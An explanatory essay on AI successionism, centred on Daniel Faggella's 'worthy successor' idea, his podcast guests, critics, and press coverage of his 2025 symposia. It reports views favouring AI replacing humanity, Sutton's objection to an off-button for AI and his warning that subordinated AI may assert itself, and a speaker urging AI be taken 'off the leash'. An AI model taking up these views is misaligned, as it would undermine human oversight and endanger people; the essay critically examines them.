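Richard Sutton is the best-known scientist to welcome AI successors. He won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, the training of AI by reward. His August 2024 episode is titled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". A year later, he explained his reasons at greater length to Dwarkesh Patel in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. He argued that no government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level. Over time, he said, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power, so either AI or humans augmented by it will succeed us.

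According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and he warned that AI held in an inferior position might eventually assert itself as humanity's successor anyway.

Faggella agrees with Sutton that humans will not stay in charge forever. But even if succession is inevitable, not every form of it is good, just as it matters how someone dies even though death is certain. Faggella's proposed global body also conflicts directly with Sutton's starting point, because it would let nations agree on a direction. Sutton's moral argument applies only to AI whose interests count. Servitude cannot wrong a machine that feels nothing, so Faggella's question about consciousness has to be answered first.

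Ben Goertzel, who heads the AI company SingularityNET and helped popularize the term AGI, is closer to Faggella's outlook. He was the lead organizer of the Panama City conference, and Faggella often recommends his *Cosmist Manifesto* as a frank account of posthuman futures. They disagree about regulation. Faggella proposes international rules, whereas Goertzel's first episode, in April 2024, is called "Regulating AGI May Do More Harm Than Good".

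Goertzel returned in March 2026 with a vision of many AI minds evolving together. An automated summary in Rephonic's *The Trajectory*, a rough guide to a long conversation, lists military AI and international tension among his main worries. It describes his remedy as decentralization, with diverse AI systems that keep one another in check and start from the values of joy, growth and choice. This might stop any one system or company from dominating, but it is less clear that it would protect people, since AI systems can balance one another's power without having any reason to look after humans.

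### Guests who doubt that AI could be a successor

In 2026 Faggella also interviewed several thinkers who question whether a computer could have the traits he wants. Terrence Deacon, an emeritus anthropologist and cognitive scientist at Berkeley, was the guest on the May episode *AI Is a “Deep Fake of Intelligence”*. Deacon argues that large language models are statistical models of human text that imitate language convincingly but do not want anything, know anything or care what is true. In his view, a model could outperform people at every intellectual task and still have nothing at stake in the result.

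Stuart Kauffman, who has studied the origins of life for more than 50 years, made a related argument in August: living things build themselves out of matter, whereas computers only move symbols, so more computing power will not make AI alive. He would be more wary of robots that could construct themselves. Self-construction is close to the original biological meaning of autopoiesis, a term Faggella uses more loosely. Faggella could answer that he cares about a mind's power to create value, not about how it maintains its body. That answers Kauffman but not Deacon, who denies that today's models have minds.

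The philosopher David Pearce went further in September. He calls a digital mind an oxymoron, because he thinks computers cannot bind separate pieces of information into a single experience, as animal brains do. Pearce also disagrees with Faggella about value. He believes the pleasure-pain axis is nature's own measure of how bad things are, and that humanity's overriding duty is to end suffering throughout the living world. Faggella responded by linking the episode to an essay titled "Negative Utilitarianism Won't Take Us Where We Need to Go". Negative utilitarians give priority to reducing suffering, so they would see little reason to risk new kinds of misery for the sake of new kinds of value.

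Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, doubts the moral part of the "worthy successor" idea. In *The Trajectory*, Faggella summarizes Wolfram's view as being that goodness, suffering and moral progress may have no meaning outside the present human context. If so, nobody can say that a distant successor is worthier than we are, because the comparison needs a shared standard.

The evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry accepts that AI could start a major new stage in evolution, but sees that as the danger. He told Faggella in September that people should fear AI's capacity to evolve more than its intelligence or any consciousness it might have. An AI that could copy itself with variations would come under natural selection, which favors whatever spreads. Szathmáry fears something very close to one of the two traits Faggella hopes for. A successor that keeps evolving might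 lose the values that made it worthy.

Faggella has kept the premise, but his questions have become more basic. For two years his series had asked which minds should inherit the flame. After May 2026 he began Stewarding the Flame, in which he asks guests what the flame itself is, meaning what life has that nonlife lacks. Kauffman and Szathmáry have both been guests.

### Replies from outside the show

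Few AI safety researchers have answered Faggella by name outside his own podcast. Most respond to the general view, as the LessWrong writers who attack successionism do. Some of the most relevant arguments predate his essay.

In "Value Is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future that did not inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing worthwhile. For example, a mind that shared every human value except our dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. Faggella's demand for autopoiesis guards against this outcome. But Yudkowsky meant boredom as one example of the many parts of human values, any of which could prove essential, and Faggella's two traits are unlikely to cover them all.

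Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on making AI share human aims, was more sympathetic. In "When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?" (2018), he asked which AI systems would be a "good successor" even if their preferences differed from ours. He thought the question deserved research, partly because such a successor could be a fallback if alignment failed. He also warned that people's sympathy for AI could mislead them. Faggella's subtitle, by contrast, calls a worthy successor "the purpose of AGI".

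Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, asked why the idea attracts people. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) argues that the prospect of an AI catastrophe is painful to think about, so beliefs that make humanity's replacement seem noble or inevitable will spread whether or not they are true. This is a good reason to be suspicious of such beliefs, but it does not show that they are false. The explanation also fits Faggella less well than most proponents, because in 2016, when few people worried about AI, he was already writing about minds that would supersede us.

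### Faggella and the accelerationists

There is even less on record from accelerationists. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, does not seem to have published a reply to Faggella, and none of the movement's leaders appeared on the podcast in its first two years. Sutton and Goertzel are the closest substitutes, but neither speaks for e/acc.

In the accelerationist movement's founding posts of 2022, Verdon and his fellow writers said they had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of intelligence and life. Faggella made the same point in New York with his remark about chromosomes. The accelerationists also looked forward to new forms of awareness in silicon, so they share Faggella's hope for conscious machines.

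Verdon and Faggella disagree about how to create posthuman minds. Verdon trusts competition and free markets to produce better minds, and regards attempts to slow AI as futile or harmful. Faggella expects an arms race to favor power over consciousness, so the fastest route could produce the wrong kind of mind. Verdon's best answer is that a global authority strong enough to slow AI everywhere could also abuse its power or stop progress permanently. Faggella's governance plan does not fully address those risks.

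Early in their January 2026 conversation, Wright and Faggella discussed whether his views make him a successionist. He is one by the usual definition, but the label also covers people who would welcome almost any smarter successor, which he would not. They later discussed which succession scenarios to avoid.

They then compared successionism with accelerationism. The two views are independent, since one concerns who should eventually lead and the other how fast to develop AI. Verdon holds both. Someone who wants rapid progress on AI for medicine, with humans permanently in charge, is only an accelerationist. Faggella is a successionist who wants to slow down, so he would side with Bengio and Russell in any vote on restraining the present race, even though his hopes for the distant future are closer to Verdon's.

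## The 2025 symposia and the press reaction

In 2025 Faggella took the worthy successor idea from his podcast to two invitation-only symposia, in San Francisco and New York. The events drew him attention from the general press, which had mostly ignored his views on posthuman minds.

### The San Francisco symposium

Kylie Robison reported on the first event for Wired in *Inside the AI Party at the End of the World* (June 2025). About 100 people from AI laboratories and intellectual circles met in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025), a summary for company lawyers in Today's General Counsel. Faggella told Wired that he had organized the event because people at the big laboratories know that AGI is likely to end humanity but "don't talk about it because the incentives don't permit it". Tangermann repeated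 the remark in *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*, on the technology site Futurism.

Faggella was only half right. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But they seldom discuss in public whether humanity's replacement could ever be a good outcome, and a company with customers has an obvious reason to avoid that question.

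Faggella claimed on LinkedIn that his guests included founders of AI companies worth up to $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". He was promoting his own event, and neither Tangermann nor Today's General Counsel names any guests other than the speakers.

AI safety researchers usually try to align AI with human values. The writer Ginevera Davis, one of the speakers, argued that hard-coding those values into a machine may be futile. She instead proposed "cosmic alignment", which means designing AI to look for deeper, universal values that humans have not yet discovered.

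It is easy to accept the first part of her argument, that people cannot list everything they care about, disagree with one another, and change their minds. But a machine searching for universal values would still need a way to recognize them, which its designers would have to supply. Suppose the machine studied the question for years and concluded that the highest value was perfect stillness, so all life should end. If the designers overruled this conclusion because it was monstrous, they would be aligning AI with human values again; otherwise, they would be trusting the machine with everything. Cosmic alignment also requires universal values to exist, which Faggella had denied in his essay on governance.

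The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson warned in his talk that people are building AI without understanding consciousness, so they may create something they cannot trust or enslave something that can suffer. He thought machines should learn to pursue "the good".

Johnson's theory about part of what "the good" might be is called the Symmetry Theory of Valence ("valence" means how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is). He assumes that some mathematical object could represent every feature of an experience exactly, and proposes that the more symmetrical this object is, the better the experience feels. The Trajectory's *Symmetry, Beauty, and the Shape of Consciousness*, an interview he later gave Faggella, links to his paper on the theory.

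If he is right, researchers could in principle calculate whether a machine was suffering without relying on its own statements, which would help Faggella a great deal. But nobody knows how to derive the right mathematical object from a brain, let alone from a data center, so the theory cannot settle any real case. It also measures only pleasantness, so a mind that listened blissfully to one symphony forever would score very well.

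Faggella spoke last and made his case for axiological cosmism.

### The New York symposium

The second symposium took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Samuel attended and wrote about it in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, which Vox published in May 2026. Faggella's side let her attend on the condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name. She reported that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy.

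The best-known dissenter was Brad Carson, a former congressman and Under Secretary of the Army who now leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He told the audience that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Faggella called him brave and told him that he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him. Faggella also interviewed Carson on The Trajectory about competition between the United States and China over AGI.

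The rest of the audience held a range of views. Afterwards, a couple of dozen people went for drinks on a hotel balcony, and Samuel found that some of them did not call themselves AI successionists. Some were transhumanists, who hoped eventually to upload their minds to computers. Others wanted humanity to have descendants that were no longer human.

A biologist told her that AI should work out how best to merge with humans, and that people should then "take it off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution and theirs. He expected only a select group of humans to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be acceptable if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they learn from human writing.

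The researcher's argument is weak even by Faggella's standards, because training on human text guarantees neither consciousness nor autopoiesis. A library also preserves human writing, but nobody would say that a dead civilization lives on in its library in the sense that matters to the people who died. The researcher, whose opinion was the most extreme Samuel heard that evening, would require much less of a successor than Faggella would.

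### How the press classified Faggella

Other outlets retold Robison's story with varying care. Tangermann called the event a "lavish party." He also called its vision largely fantastical, because he thought AGI was still a long way off. His skepticism dated quickly, and by November 2026 the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who had just moved to San Francisco, was hearing many people there say that AI might begin to improve itself within months (Teslo, 2026, *Handing over humanity*).

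*El día después de la humanidad* ("The day after humanity"), an article in the Argentine business newspaper El Cronista, said in its headline that the world's most powerful minds had met to decide who would inherit the Earth, though nobody in the mansion had the power to decide that. The article also presented Faggella's remark about the laboratories as revealing what their executives privately think, when it was only his opinion of them.

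Still, the early reports were fair about what he wanted done. Tangermann ended by quoting Faggella's statement that he was running "an advocacy group for the slowing down of AI progress", and Today's General Counsel reported his warning that the race to AGI was reckless. Coverage became less fair when writers began to describe him as part of a movement.

Later in 2025, David A. Price published an essay in the Wall Street Journal about people he called "cheerful apocalyptics". *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore's Futurism article about the essay, summed up their philosophy as letting advanced AI loose and accepting whatever follows. Its examples include Sutton, Larry Page and Faggella. Sutton and Faggella both spoke to Price on the record, so their views were not secret, contrary to the headline. Faggella told Price, in cruder terms, that opposable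 thumbs would not be the permanent home of all moral value.

Sutton and Faggella differ over control. Sutton compared AI to a child and asked Price whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Faggella's plan for international governance is much closer to having such a button, at least until the successor has shown that it deserves to be free of it.

Landymore also finds a contradiction in the movement, whose members call humanity expendable yet give it an essential role in the cosmos as a stepping stone. The two claims are compatible, since humanity could be necessary for producing a successor and unnecessary afterward. He asks a better question when he asks why anyone should care about producing one, and he is right that a cosmic role for humanity would need an argument.

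Samuel's article links Faggella to Verdon's accelerationist movement, e/acc, which she says amplifies the successionist vision. She lists admirers of e/acc including the investor Marc Andreessen, who named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator and invested in Verdon's company. She then argues that successionists are building political power with links to the authoritarian right, partly because some technology billionaires want colonies beyond the reach of democratic governments.

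These connections run through Verdon and his admirers, and are better evidence of accelerationism's influence than of the appeal of handing the world to machines. Sam Altman's message to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me", is a boast about speed. The article presents Elon Musk as an example of the urge to found colonies, but also says he disagreed with Page about letting digital minds take over. Faggella's own statements support Samuel's account of his hopes for the distant future, but not his inclusion in a political alliance to develop AI as fast as possible, which he has argued against since at least 2019.

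Samuel later discussed her article with Sean Illing in *The people who want AI to replace us*, an episode of Vox's podcast The Gray Area. The show notes describe successionism as a growing movement that borrows from old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence, and they warn against worshipping AI. The comparison to religion suits Verdon better than Faggella, who asks people to examine a successor before they trust it. But it is partly fair to Faggella too, because his image of the flame and the torch does sound religious.

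The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the category misleads readers, because many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to replace our species. They want to become the posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres compares the successionists' plan to releasing an invasive species on an island, and the other plan to transforming the island's own inhabitants. Torres expects ordinary humans to disappear in both cases, because posthumans would have no use for them and would want their resources.

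This usefully corrects the label, but it corrects less in Samuel's reporting, since she described both groups on the balcony. Faggella also falls on both sides of Torres's line, since his older essays welcomed both kinds of posthuman. On the prediction that ordinary humans would disappear, Torres asks why posthumans would keep people who were useless and in the way. One possible answer is that keeping them would take very few resources, as Bostrom and Shulman's figure of 0.01 percent suggests, though the posthumans would still have to care enough to provide those resources.

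The most direct criticism of Faggella by name came from David Shapiro, a writer on AI who says he used to believe that humanity was a stepping stone to machine life. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) takes the case for replacement seriously. He accepts that machines will surpass people in nearly every meaningful ability, but denies that they should therefore take over. He argues that Faggella must show that humanity is inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and that the case for replacement rests on misanthropy.

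Parents who hope their children will surpass them need not despise themselves, and Faggella's horseshoe crab argument requires only that something better than humanity is possible. But Shapiro also asks who has the authority to declare a successor superior and why being superior would entitle it to rule, and those questions need answers whether or not Faggella is a misanthrope.

Faggella does not seem to have published a reply to any of these articles. The closest he came was a January 2026 conversation with Wright about the successionist label. A third symposium does not appear to have attracted press attention. He has continued the discussion mainly through the podcast and The Trajectory's "Philosophy Circle" calls, in which listeners can question its speakers live.

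### How influential the view has become

Samuel wrote that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Her best evidence is that people from three leading AI companies and several policy institutes came to the New York symposium. Their presence shows that they were interested, but it does not show that they agreed, just as Carson's does not, and it is not evidence of company policy. Samuel notes that most AI companies aim to align their systems with human values, a goal she says successionists oppose.

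Faggella also chose whom to invite, and people who found the idea repellent had little reason to attend. He conceded in a joke to Carson that the attendees were unlike the rest of the country. The ban on naming most speakers probably made them more candid, but readers cannot tell whether the researcher who accepted human extinction runs a department or had just been hired. An anonymous survey of employees at the main laboratories would be much better evidence of their views than any number of conversations at the event.

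A small group could still matter. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that the people who believe humans should get out of AI's way are few but hold very influential positions. Qureshi, summarizing an interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a similar argument that so few people have the skills to build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs may affect decisions for all of civilization. The same interview describes "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. If so, an engineer there may find it socially easier to welcome a successor than to ask for a pause, whatever their private views.

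Shapiro thinks the group that shares Faggella's view is growing but small, and he doubts that even a sizable minority of the public would join it. He adds that nobody will invest in humanity's replacement, because investors want to go on existing. But that argument applies only to deliberate replacement. Faggella worries that companies in the AI race could bring about a replacement while trying only to beat one another, and Shapiro himself considers the possibility that people will hand over control through many small, convenient decisions.

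In San Francisco, Teslo encountered resignation to AI rule, which may be more common than enthusiasm for succession. An employee of a large AI laboratory told her that he expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said he would prefer a different outcome, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he was more afraid that everyone would die. Many people she met also saw giving control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. A reporter who counted everyone expecting AI to take charge as a successionist would include this employee, although he did not want it to happen.
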